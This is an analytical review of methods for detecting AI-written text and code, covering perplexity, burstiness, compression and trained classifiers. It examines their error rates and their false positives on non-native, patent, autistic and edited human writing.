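Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured the idea behind burstiness in more detail. They argue that people mix routine language with sudden surprises, while the surprisal of model-written text is unnaturally even. Their detector, DivEye, uses an ordinary language model to calculate the surprisal of every token, then computes nine statistics from those values.

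| Sequence | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Surprisal, Sₜ | Mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis |
| Change in surprisal, ΔSₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁ | Mean, variance |
| Change in the change, ΔSₜ − ΔSₜ₋₁ | Variance, entropy, autocorrelation |

Skewness is positive when a few tokens are far more surprising than the rest, and kurtosis is high when extreme values are common. The changes in surprisal from one token to the next add information about order. A text with surprisals of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 has the same mean and variance as one with 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5, but surprisal changes once in the first text and five times in the second.

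One of the nine statistics, the mean change in surprisal from one token to the next, can contribute very little. The changes sum to the last surprisal minus the first, so their mean is (S_N − S₁)/(N − 1). This is close to zero for any long text and depends only on the surprisals of the first and last tokens.

A small classifier trained on labelled texts turns the nine numbers into a verdict, so DivEye combines the zero-shot and trained approaches. Basani and Chen checked the premise on 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. The machine essays had lower average surprisal and clearly lower variance. In the best cases, DivEye beat zero-shot detectors by 33.2% and improved existing detectors by 18.7% when combined with them.

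In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) measure how shuffling a text changes its perplexity. They suspected that models are good at making each sentence follow from the last but do not plan the whole text, so shuffling should disrupt machine text more than human text. Their program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence. It uses a small model, GPT-Neo by default, to compute the perplexity before and after shuffling.

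The program computes five features from the two perplexities: their sum, difference, ratio, the logarithm of the ratio and the percentage change. If shuffling raises the perplexity from 12 to 18, the difference is 6 and the ratio is 1.5. La Cava and Tagarelli had already fitted two probability curves to each of these features, one for human texts and one for machine texts of the same kind. The program labels each feature human or machine according to which curve is higher at the observed value, and the majority label becomes the verdict. It can also reject a feature whose value is implausible under both curves.

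Across eight kinds of text and 18 languages, the method achieved false-positive rates up to 17 times lower than earlier detectors. But the votes are less independent than they seem, because the ratio, its logarithm and the percentage change all carry the same information. With perfectly fitted curves, those three would always agree and could outvote the other two. Fitting the curves also requires known human and machine examples of each kind of text, although La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot.

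### Predictable but harder to compress

Gzip, a general-purpose compression program, offers another measure of predictability. It shortens a file by replacing strings of characters that have already occurred in it, without using any information about English. In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu compared gzip with GPT-2 perplexity on 200 texts from M4, a public collection of human and machine writing, in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*.

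| Measure | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 40.0 ± 19.3 | 30.2 ± 12.2 |
| Compressed size / original size | 0.541 ± 0.03 | 0.587 ± 0.04 |

The machine text was more predictable to a language model but compressed less well. Creanga and Dinu suggest that models choose predictable words while drawing on a wider vocabulary than people do. After a model has used "shows", for example, "demonstrates" may be just as predictable, but gzip can't encode it as a repeat of the earlier word. In the wider M4 sample, 76% of the verbs in a typical machine text were distinct, compared with 57% in a typical human text.

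Length may explain some of this. Short texts contain less repetition for gzip to compress and fewer repeated verbs. The machine texts in the wider sample averaged about 50 verbs, compared with 62 in the human ones. Most of the machine texts came from BLOOMZ, an older open model, so current assistants may behave differently.

The perplexity gap is modest compared with the spread within each group. If perplexities followed bell curves with these means and spreads, the AUROC would be about 0.67. The same calculation for the compression ratio gives roughly 0.8, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if machine text were more predictable.

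Creanga and Dinu also report that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.217 and an accuracy of 50.3%. An AUROC so far below 0.5 suggests that the score was reversed, because a low Binoculars ratio indicates machine text, while AUROC is usually calculated as if a high score does. *DACTYL* (2025) and *CrisisFake* (2026) correct for this by multiplying the ratio by −1 before evaluating it. Creanga and Dinu do not mention such a step or state which direction they used.

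Reversing the score would turn 0.217 into 0.783, a respectable result and better than the estimate for perplexity alone. A reversed score is the more likely explanation, since the machine texts did have lower perplexity, but only the code could confirm it. The 50.3% accuracy looks like a separate problem. A detector would get about that if half the texts were human and nearly all the scores fell on the same side of its threshold.

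### Trained classifiers

Pangram is a classifier trained on human and AI-generated text, and it does not calculate perplexity. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) of Pangram Labs describe starting with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They had language models write "synthetic mirrors" of a sample of these, which closely matched the content of the originals. Without this matching, the classifier could have learned, for example, to label restaurant reviews as human and essays as AI-generated.

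After the first round of training, most examples were too easy to improve the classifier further. So Emi and Spero ran it over the large pool of human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged as AI, created mirrors of them and trained it again. This procedure, called hard-negative mining, concentrates training on the human writing that the detector would otherwise misclassify.

In *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, Emi (2025) argues against zero-shot scores. Besides the problems of memorised texts and dependence on the scoring model, Emi notes that the companies behind the leading assistants do not always release token probabilities. A fixed formula also cannot improve with more data, whereas further training cut Pangram's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.01%, according to Emi, whose figure comes from the company that sells the detector.

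Trained classifiers can fail on writing unlike their training data. Emi and Spero tested the Pangram classifier for this by removing all email from its training set. The classifier then wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the messages in an archive from Enron, the collapsed energy company, as AI-written. After training on most of the archive, it made no errors on 1,000 messages held back for testing.

Sources disagree about which kind of detector GPTZero is. Epoch AI, a research group that tested it in June 2026, says it relies on perplexity and burstiness. Xu and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper on base models, call it a supervised neural classifier. GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, updated in July 2026, supports Xu and colleagues. It states that the detector stopped using both measures in autumn 2023, when the company moved to deep learning. Epoch AI's description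 therefore fits the detector of early 2023 rather than the version it tested.

According to Adam and colleagues, the current system learns from labelled texts and sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, with a separate prediction for each sentence. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in a score such as "50% AI", which could mean that half the document is machine-made or that the detector is unsure about all of it. The training data also includes AI texts altered by paraphrasing tools. Users can dispute a verdict, which helps the company find the kinds of writing the detector handles badly.

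Vendors' own comparisons are a poor guide to which product is better. Pangram and GPTZero each came out ahead in their own test, though the tests used different versions and texts. In Pangram's test, Emi and Spero (2024) found that GPTZero missed 10% of AI text, while Pangram's overall accuracy was 99%. In GPTZero's test, Adam and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero caught more than 97% of AI text in every domain, with false-positive rates below 1%, while Pangram caught less than 90% in some domains.

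Outside researchers have also found both products accurate. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested them on 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark, and on texts from recent models, and neither made an error. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports average accuracies of 98.2% for Pangram and 90.9% for GPTZero across five kinds of text and eight models. But public benchmarks may overstate a trained classifier's accuracy. GPTZero regularly collects public datasets for training, so it may have already seen some of the test texts.

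### Epoch AI's test of three commercial detectors

Epoch AI built its own test set with 495 human passages of about 500 words each from 99 well-known authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All date from before 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, another trained classifier.

Epoch AI generated the machine-written text with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject of its choice. It then wrote a second piece on that subject from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". With 99 authors and three models, this produced 297 passages of each type. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on formatting.

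| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Style-imitating AI missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

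Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages. Of the 19 that Originality.ai flagged, 16 were fiction. If the 495 passages were independent, zero errors would make a true false-positive rate above about 0.6% unlikely. But each author supplied five passages, and if a detector tends to give all of an author's passages the same verdict, the evidence is closer to zero errors in 99, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. The passages were also publicly available, so the detectors' developers may have trained on some of them. And the authors were established writers, so the result is weak evidence about patent drafters or people writing in a second language.

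The detectors caught almost all AI texts written from plain prompts. When the prompt included five sample passages and asked the model to imitate them, each detector missed between 10% and 18% of the texts, even without a paraphrasing tool or manual editing. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned a verdict of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because a machine had written the whole passage. Counting those verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

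All three detectors did worst on scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations and GPTZero missed 36%, while Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5's, missing 39%. Each figure is based on only 33 passages. Epoch AI does not explain the pattern, but scientific papers follow strict conventions, which may leave human and machine authors less room to differ.

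## Which human writing gets flagged as AI

Legal rules, small vocabularies, and conventions like those of scientific papers make human writing predictable by narrowing the writer's choice of the next word. A detector that relies on predictability counts this as evidence of AI.

### How rules and limited vocabulary lower surprisal

Suppose a scientist has written "The results", and a scoring model gives "show" a probability of 0.5, "suggest" 0.25, and "indicate" and "reveal" 0.125 each. A scientist who uses all four verbs in those proportions averages 1.75 bits of surprisal at this point. One who always writes "show" averages 1 bit, perhaps because it is the only verb they feel sure of, or because it is standard in their field. Software that samples at a very low temperature lowers surprisal in the same way, since it picks the most likely word nearly every time.

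Patent drafters have even less choice of words. If a claim mentions "an antenna" and later "the aerial", a reader may wonder whether these are the same part, so drafters repeat the original term exactly. After a mention or two, a language model can predict the repeated term almost perfectly.

Mistakes, by contrast, raise perplexity. If a writer puts "depends of" instead of "depends on", and the model gives "of" a probability of 0.01, the mistake adds about 6.6 bits, enough to cancel the reduction from nearly nine safe choices of "show". Schnell notes that people writing in a second language may rely on a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions, which lowers perplexity. But they may also make more mistakes, so the net effect has to be measured.

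Mistakes in English do not necessarily keep a writer from being flagged. *Who Writes What* (2025) suggests that a trained detector could flag unidiomatic English because it differs from the native-level writing in the training data, and could also flag advanced learners because their polished prose resembles a model's.

### Essays by people learning English

The best-known measurement dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

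Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 were flagged by all seven. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. The 18 essays also had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, so the detectors probably shared a weakness. Agreement among such detectors is therefore weaker evidence of AI writing than it seems.

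Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays to sound like a non-native speaker's, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

The result for the American essays is the less convincing of the two, because ChatGPT had rewritten them, so the detectors were partly right to flag them. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and the detectors became much less likely to flag those. Word choice evidently affected these detectors more than AI involvement did.

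The original gap between the two groups is harder to interpret because the writers differed in age, country and task as well as first language. Thirteen-year-olds don't usually have large vocabularies either, and spelling mistakes may have raised the perplexity of their essays.

Liang and colleagues compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and still did after adjusting for review scores (p = 0.033). This is modest evidence, and country is a crude proxy for first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, make the same objection to a study by Wang and colleagues that treated authors at American institutions as native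 speakers.

The 61% figure is also out of date. It comes from seven detectors as they stood on 15 March 2023, listed in Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026). They included Originality.ai and GPTZero, which then still used perplexity and burstiness. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, and Liang and colleagues warned that newer models might give different results.

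Some later studies found far fewer errors. In the study that Du and Koga criticise, detectors classified 97% to 100% of human-written medical letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of the letters after ChatGPT had polished them. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, cites a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. HEPI still concludes that error rates vary widely between tools and are highest for students who learned English later.

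Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, examined manuscripts by one second-language academic whose work AI detectors had repeatedly flagged. They checked for five features: low perplexity, low burstiness, many set phrases, consistent formality and a small range of words. They then simulated two kinds of detector. One flagged texts in which these features were frequent, which was 62% of the manuscripts. The other flagged texts that had at least three of the features together, which was 38%. Only 7.8% of the manuscripts had four or five.

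This plausibly explains why one person keeps getting flagged. But the researchers chose a writer whom detectors already flagged and built the simulated detectors themselves, so the percentages don't estimate how often real detectors flag second-language writers.

### Manuscripts before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* compares 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers with versions corrected by a native-speaking editor. Author and subject stay the same within each pair, so any change in the score should come from the editing, not from differences between groups of people. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the study's three authors. About 53% were academic work and 38% were for admissions, and the median length was 950 words.

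The company forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting but lets them use it to check grammar. The best evidence of how often detectors flag human writing therefore comes from the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The table shows how often seven of the 13 detectors flagged these documents, and the rule for turning each detector's scores into verdicts. RoBERTa is OpenAI's 2019 classifier for GPT-2 text, and RADAR and MAGE are also trained classifiers.

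| Detector | Flags a document if | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Mean log-probability per token is above −5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-rank | Mean log-rank is below 5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Score is above 0 | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Ratio is above 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | AI probability is above 0.5 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | AI probability is above 0.5 | 88.3% | 86.4% |
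| MAGE | AI probability is above 0.5 | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for the same documents, such as 24.7% and 30.1% for Fast-DetectGPT, but they also show that editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a document and MAGE less likely. Heavier editing tended to produce larger shifts, but the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts.

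The result for Fast-DetectGPT seems to conflict with the finding of Liang and colleagues, who reduced false flags by making non-native writing sound more native. The kind of change probably explains the difference. Liang and colleagues told ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, which tends to raise surprisal. Wordvice's editors corrected grammar and phrasing, which removes surprising mistakes, but hardly widened the vocabulary. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose only from 0.407 to 0.412. If this explanation is right, correcting a writer's English can make a false flag more likely unless it also makes the wording more varied. The study did not test the effect of mistakes separately, so this remains a conjecture.

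### Patent claims

Banerjee compared 500 granted telecom patents with 500 counterparts that a language model had generated using five prompting strategies. Binoculars flagged 78.3% of the individual human-written claims as AI, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 61.3%, and DetectGPT flagged 80.5%.

Banerjee used small scoring models in the main experiment so that they would run on hardware a patent professional might have, a consumer graphics card with about 8 GB of memory. The errors persisted when Banerjee used a data-centre processor to run Falcon-7B and GPT-J-6B, the larger scoring models in the detectors' published versions. They also persisted with a different generator. In three other patent classes, covering medical preparations, organic chemistry and wind turbines, the mean false-positive rate was 84.6%.

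As an alternative to perplexity, Banerjee trained a simple classifier on seven measures of linguistic complexity, without language-model probabilities. It reached 74.0% accuracy but still wrongly flagged 28.1% of human texts. This was a gain of 13 percentage points over perplexity alone at a comparable setting. If that gain is in accuracy and half the test texts were human, the classifier caught about 76% of the machine texts and perplexity caught about 50%. Flagging texts at random, at the same false-positive rate, would have caught 28%. Perplexity therefore carries some information about who wrote a patent, but far too little to support an accusation.

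### Why Binoculars flagged 78% of claims and almost no manuscripts

Binoculars flagged 78% of patent claims but 0.0% of Wordvice's documents. One obvious difference is length, because a patent claim is normally a single sentence. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so short human texts are more likely to cross a threshold by chance. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) found that another detector flagged shorter Reddit posts more often than longer ones. It also cites Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities and reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum.

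But length can explain only part of the rate. Chance variation pushes scores up about as often as down, so it couldn't put 78% of claims on the machine side of Binoculars' threshold unless the typical claim already belonged there.

The scoring model is also an unlikely explanation, since the patent results held up with Falcon-7B. Genre is a better explanation, because patent claims repeat fixed terms in a fixed structure, while writers have more freedom in application essays and research papers. The problem also appeared in four unrelated technical fields, which suggests that it comes from the form of a claim rather than its subject.

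The threshold may matter even more. *Style as a Confound* converts each detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. For Binoculars, it gives the conversion as

AI score = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(r − 1)))

where r is the ratio. This score passes 0.5 when r is above 1. But in the method that Hans and colleagues published, a low ratio indicates a machine, and the detector flags a text when the ratio is below 0.901. If r is their ratio, the study applied the rule backwards.

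The unedited documents from 2018 to 2022 had an average converted score of 0.384, or a ratio of about 0.905. That is barely above the published threshold, so the usual rule might have flagged nearly half of the documents instead of none. In the most heavily edited documents, log-likelihood, log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT scores all moved towards AI, while the Binoculars score moved slightly towards human. This also weakly suggests that the Binoculars score was reversed.

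The researchers may have divided the two quantities the other way round. A high r would then indicate a machine, and the rule would make sense. The usual ratio would be about 1.1, and the documents would look clearly human. Only the code could show which version they used. Until someone checks it, the 0.0% is poor evidence that Binoculars is safe for academic writers, and it may not conflict with the patent result.

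### What a 100% false-positive rate shows

Log-rank flagged every document in the 2018–2022 set, and log-likelihood flagged 99.8%. These rates mainly reflect where the researchers set the thresholds, so they don't show that predictability is useless for academic writing.

The study's log-likelihood detector flags any text with a mean log-probability above −5 per token, which is a perplexity below e⁵, or about 148. The human texts that Creanga and Dinu scored with GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 40, and the human web text in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment had a perplexity of 12. A threshold of 148 would therefore flag nearly all ordinary prose, whoever wrote it. The log-rank threshold is similarly easy to meet, because a text is flagged if the geometric mean of its token ranks is below about 245.

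A detector can have a false-positive rate of 100% even if its score perfectly separates human from machine writing. Suppose human manuscripts have perplexities between 25 and 60, machine-written ones have perplexities between 10 and 20, and the detector flags anything below a threshold. A threshold of 148 would flag every human manuscript, but a threshold of 22 would separate the two groups without error. If both groups had the same perplexities, a threshold of 148 would still flag everyone, and no threshold would separate them. We therefore can't tell from the false-positive rate alone whether the threshold is badly calibrated or the score carries no information.

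*Style as a Confound* included no machine-written documents, so it can't show which problem log-likelihood has. The paper warns that its absolute flag rates depend on the thresholds it used. The change in the flag rate after editing also depends on the threshold, although the paper says it doesn't, because a document's verdict changes only if editing moves its score across the threshold. Log-rank had flagged every document before editing, so its rate could not increase, however much the scores rose. The average shift in score is a better measure of the effect of editing than the change in the number of flags.

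For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 5,000 scientific abstracts known to be written by humans. They then tested the detectors on abstracts that 23 versions of language models had rewritten.

| Detector | Median share of AI rewrites caught | Median AUROC |
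|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4.3% | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 2.5% | 0.67 |
| RADAR | 0.5% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.1% | 0.55 |

Random guessing would catch 1% of AI text at this setting, and two of the detectors caught less. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs above 0.5, so they could distinguish AI text from human text to some extent, but very little at a threshold strict enough to protect human authors. The main problem on this task was weak signal, and better calibration could only reduce false accusations by missing more AI text, or the reverse.

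Text rewritten by a model is hard to classify because the model starts with a person's content and much of their wording. In 2023, *AI vs. Human* used perplexity alone, with cut-offs chosen for each genre, to detect text the model had written. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 94% on scientific abstracts and 77% on wiki descriptions. But abstracts that GPT-3 had only polished had about the same range of perplexities as human ones.

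Both problems probably apply to patents. A stricter threshold would lower Binoculars' 78% rate, but Banerjee's perplexity baseline suggests that Binoculars would then miss most machine-written claims.

### Flags that low perplexity does not explain

Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and one student blamed her own "formulaic" style. To test whether detectors are biased against autistic writers, Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, each from a different user. Some came from 13 forums devoted to autism, and the researchers labeled the people who wrote these likely autistic. The rest came from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on every post.

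The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the likely-autistic group and 1.5% of the others. After Chambers and Kelley adjusted for length, perplexity and several other features, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the likely-autistic group. Because that group's posts were shorter on average, Chambers and Kelley also tested 33,216 longer posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher.

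Low perplexity did not cause this gap, even though posts with lower perplexity were more likely to get flagged in the first test. Average perplexity and burstiness were about the same in the two groups, and slightly higher in the likely-autistic one. Chambers and Kelley note that researchers describe autistic language as repetitive and formal but also as idiosyncratic, with unusual phrases and invented words. These two tendencies might cancel out in a perplexity score. The GPT-2 detector is a trained classifier and may rely on features other than perplexity.

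The absolute difference is small, about four or five posts in every thousand, and the groups are imprecise. Some people in the autism forums are not autistic, and some in the general forums are. Such mixing would normally hide part of a real difference, as Chambers and Kelley argue. But the two sets of forums discuss different subjects, which could produce a gap without any bias against autistic style. Some of the later posts may also contain AI text. The study is therefore suggestive evidence about one detector from 2019 and does not show how current products treat autistic writers.

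The same OpenAI detector flagged fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts but 93% of the Wordvice documents. The gap could come from genre, length or how the researchers ran the detector. Whatever the cause, a single error rate can't describe the detector's performance on both sets.

### The vendors' reply

Detector companies argue that most of these results apply to an obsolete method. Emi of Pangram Labs says detectors based on perplexity and burstiness work some of the time but are too unreliable for settings such as classrooms. The companies see trained classifiers as the remedy.

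The argument is sound in principle. A classifier trained on many human- and machine-written patents can learn that "wherein" is common in both, whereas a detector that relies on perplexity treats the word as evidence of AI.

Current products make few errors on the human writing that researchers have tested. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's human passages, and Jabarian and Imas found almost no false positives from Pangram, even on short passages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on real application essays from before ChatGPT's release, and they labeled very few as "AI".

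The admissions study also found that false-positive rates depend on which verdicts an institution treats as AI use. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. Counting Pangram's "mixed" verdicts also raised its rate sharply. Applicants usually submit several essays, which increases the risk for each person. If a detector wrongly flags one essay in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an applicant with five essays has about a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag.

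Turnitin chooses to miss some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Josh Johnston, the company's vice-president of AI, said it tests to keep false positives under 1% and does not report AI scores below 20%.

Trained classifiers can still wrongly flag a lot of writing, however. Three of them, RoBERTa, RADAR and MAGE, flagged between 17% and 93% of Wordvice's unedited documents. These are older research systems, and RoBERTa and RADAR each learned from the output of a single early model, so their results are weak evidence about Pangram or GPTZero. But they do show that a classifier's error rate depends on its training data and on the kind of writing it is used on.

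There is little evidence on how commercial classifiers perform on the most formulaic genres. Neither Epoch AI's passages nor the admissions essays included patent claims, contracts, statutes, laboratory protocols or standard business letters. Banerjee did test patent claims, but only with zero-shot detectors. Pangram's low error rate on the Enron messages is encouraging for genres missing from the training data, but people write email much more freely than patent claims.

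A vendor could add patents to its training data, but this would help only as far as patent claims written by humans differ from those written by machines. Where the law leaves one natural way to write a short claim, a competent drafter and a language model may produce the same sentence, and no classifier could determine from the text which of them wrote it.

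## Detecting AI-written code

A short programming exercise can leave its author as little choice as a patent claim. Suppose a teacher asks for a Python function called `add_up` that takes a list called `numbers` and returns their sum. Many programmers would write this:

```
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
    return total
```

The exercise determines the first line. The other four lines contain 13 tokens, counting each word, number or symbol as one and ignoring spacing.

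| Line | Forced tokens | Free tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `=` `0` | `total` |
| `for n in numbers:` | `in` `numbers` `:` | `for` `n` |
| `total += n` | `total` `n` | `+=` |
| `return total` | `return` `total` | none |

The forced tokens follow from Python's syntax, the exercise, or an earlier choice. For example, once the programmer has named the running sum `total`, that name has to appear twice more. The programmer could have called the sum `result` or used a `while` loop, but the version above is more conventional.

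Suppose a scoring model gives each free token a surprisal of 2 bits and each forced one 0.05 bits. The average is then 0.65 bits per token, a perplexity of about 1.6. Naming the sum `acc`, with a surprisal of 5 bits, would raise the perplexity only to about 1.8. Nearly all the evidence about the author is in the four free tokens, and if a student and a language model choose the same four, their programs are identical. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) says code is harder to classify than prose because syntax compresses the differences that text detectors rely on.

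### Guessing the task from the code

Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues measured how much human and machine code overlap in predictability in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025). They took human solutions to simple Python problems from the public MBPP collection and had CodeLlama, an open model, solve the same problems. They calculated the average entropy of CodeLlama's next-token distributions along each program. The human and machine values overlapped heavily, whereas the same measure separated human stories from machine ones fairly well. Putting the problem statement in front of each program made the two kinds of code easier to tell apart.

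Without the problem statement, the model is uncertain about both what the program is for and how its author will write it. We can learn little about the author from uncertainty about the program's purpose. Once the model has the problem statement, most of the remaining uncertainty is about coding style.

A detector rarely has the problem statement, so the method guesses it:

1. CodeLlama reads the program and describes a task that would probably lead a language model to write similar code. It does this N times, producing descriptions t₁ to t_N.
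2. The detector puts each description in front of the program and runs CodeLlama on the combined text.
3. For each description, it averages the entropy at the program's m code tokens:

   Scoreᵢ = −(1/m) Σₖ Σᵥ P(v | earlier tokens, tᵢ) log P(v | earlier tokens, tᵢ)

The detector keeps comments in the input because they act as small task descriptions, but leaves their tokens out of the average. It then averages the N scores and labels the program human-written if the result is above a threshold, and machine-written otherwise.

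The guess can be crude. One problem in APPS, a second collection, is to determine whether Rebel spaceships can guard a set of bases against the Empire. From a solution, CodeLlama inferred only that the program should read two integers and print whether they are equal. Guessed tasks still worked almost as well on APPS, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.92 for the real tasks.

The next table gives the average AUROC over seven generators, using the larger of two CodeLlama models for detection.

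| Score | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no task | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mean log-likelihood, no task | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Entropy, one guessed task | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Entropy, four guessed tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 |

These are large gains, but the method is still too error-prone for a classroom. It caught about 84% of machine-written programs at a false-positive rate of 10%, which would mean 30 false flags per assignment in a class of 300 honest students. It also did worse on shorter programs. The generators included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old, so the results may not hold for current models.

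### When machine code is the less predictable

*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested likelihood scores on code from more recent models. One model summarised a human-written file from a public repository as a specification. A second model, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, then wrote a new file from the specification without seeing the original. On these files, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.38, log-rank 0.42 and Binoculars 0.43.

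All three are below 0.5, so the machine code tended to look more human than the human code. Reversing the scores would bring Fast-DetectGPT only to 0.62, and Xu and colleagues found that this did not produce a usable detector. One possible explanation for the low scores is memorisation, as with *Alice in Wonderland*, since the human files were public and the scoring model may have seen them in training. The study did not test this.

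Their own detector estimates both halves of the likelihood ratio that Schnell describes. They trained one version of a small code model on machine-written files and another on human-written files, then scored each token by the difference between its log-probabilities under the two. Averaged over each file, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.838 across six kinds of AI involvement. The likelihood from the AI-trained version alone, which like perplexity omits the human half of the ratio, had an AUROC of 0.522. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human files, the detector caught 79% of the files AI wrote from specifications. It did equally well on code from four models whose output was not in its training data.

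### Locating AI-written lines

Programmers often have AI write only part of a file, so averaging over the whole file can dilute the evidence. Xu and colleagues therefore added small networks that estimate the probability of AI involvement for each line or each block of 8 or 16 lines. The table shows the share of AI-involved files caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| How AI contributed | Average over tokens | With 8-line blocks |
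|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file from a specification | 79% | 74% |
| Revised human code in place | 31% | 31% |
| Completed a file that a person had started | 12% | 26% |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 6% | 11% |

Blocks helped most when AI had written a long continuous passage. The typical AI passage is two lines long in HybridCodeAuthorship, an outside benchmark that labels the author of every line. On that benchmark, the line-level detector reached an F1 score of 62.5%, compared with 56% for the best result in the benchmark's own paper. But its AUROC for individual lines was only 0.589, so it ranked them little better than chance.

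Different versions of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022 as AI-written. The rates varied by programming language. The version that averages over tokens flagged 0.16% of Go files and 1.42% of PHP files, and the version with 16-line blocks flagged 4.31% of files in Dart, a less common language.

When judging individual lines, the detector flagged 17.3% of human-written ones as AI. The researchers had chosen a threshold that balanced false alarms against misses, and a stricter one would flag fewer lines. At their threshold, the detector would flag about 17 lines of a 100-line program that a student wrote without AI.

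### Layout, comments and formatters

In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) detected AI-written code by its style rather than its token probabilities. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features of 500,000 programs, such as indentation, blank lines, comments, name lengths and loops. On another 100,000 programs, it had an AUROC of 0.995 and an F1 score of 0.971. The reported accuracy and precision imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. The most useful features were the average numbers of leading spaces and tabs, followed by the share of blank lines and the depth of the program's nested structure.

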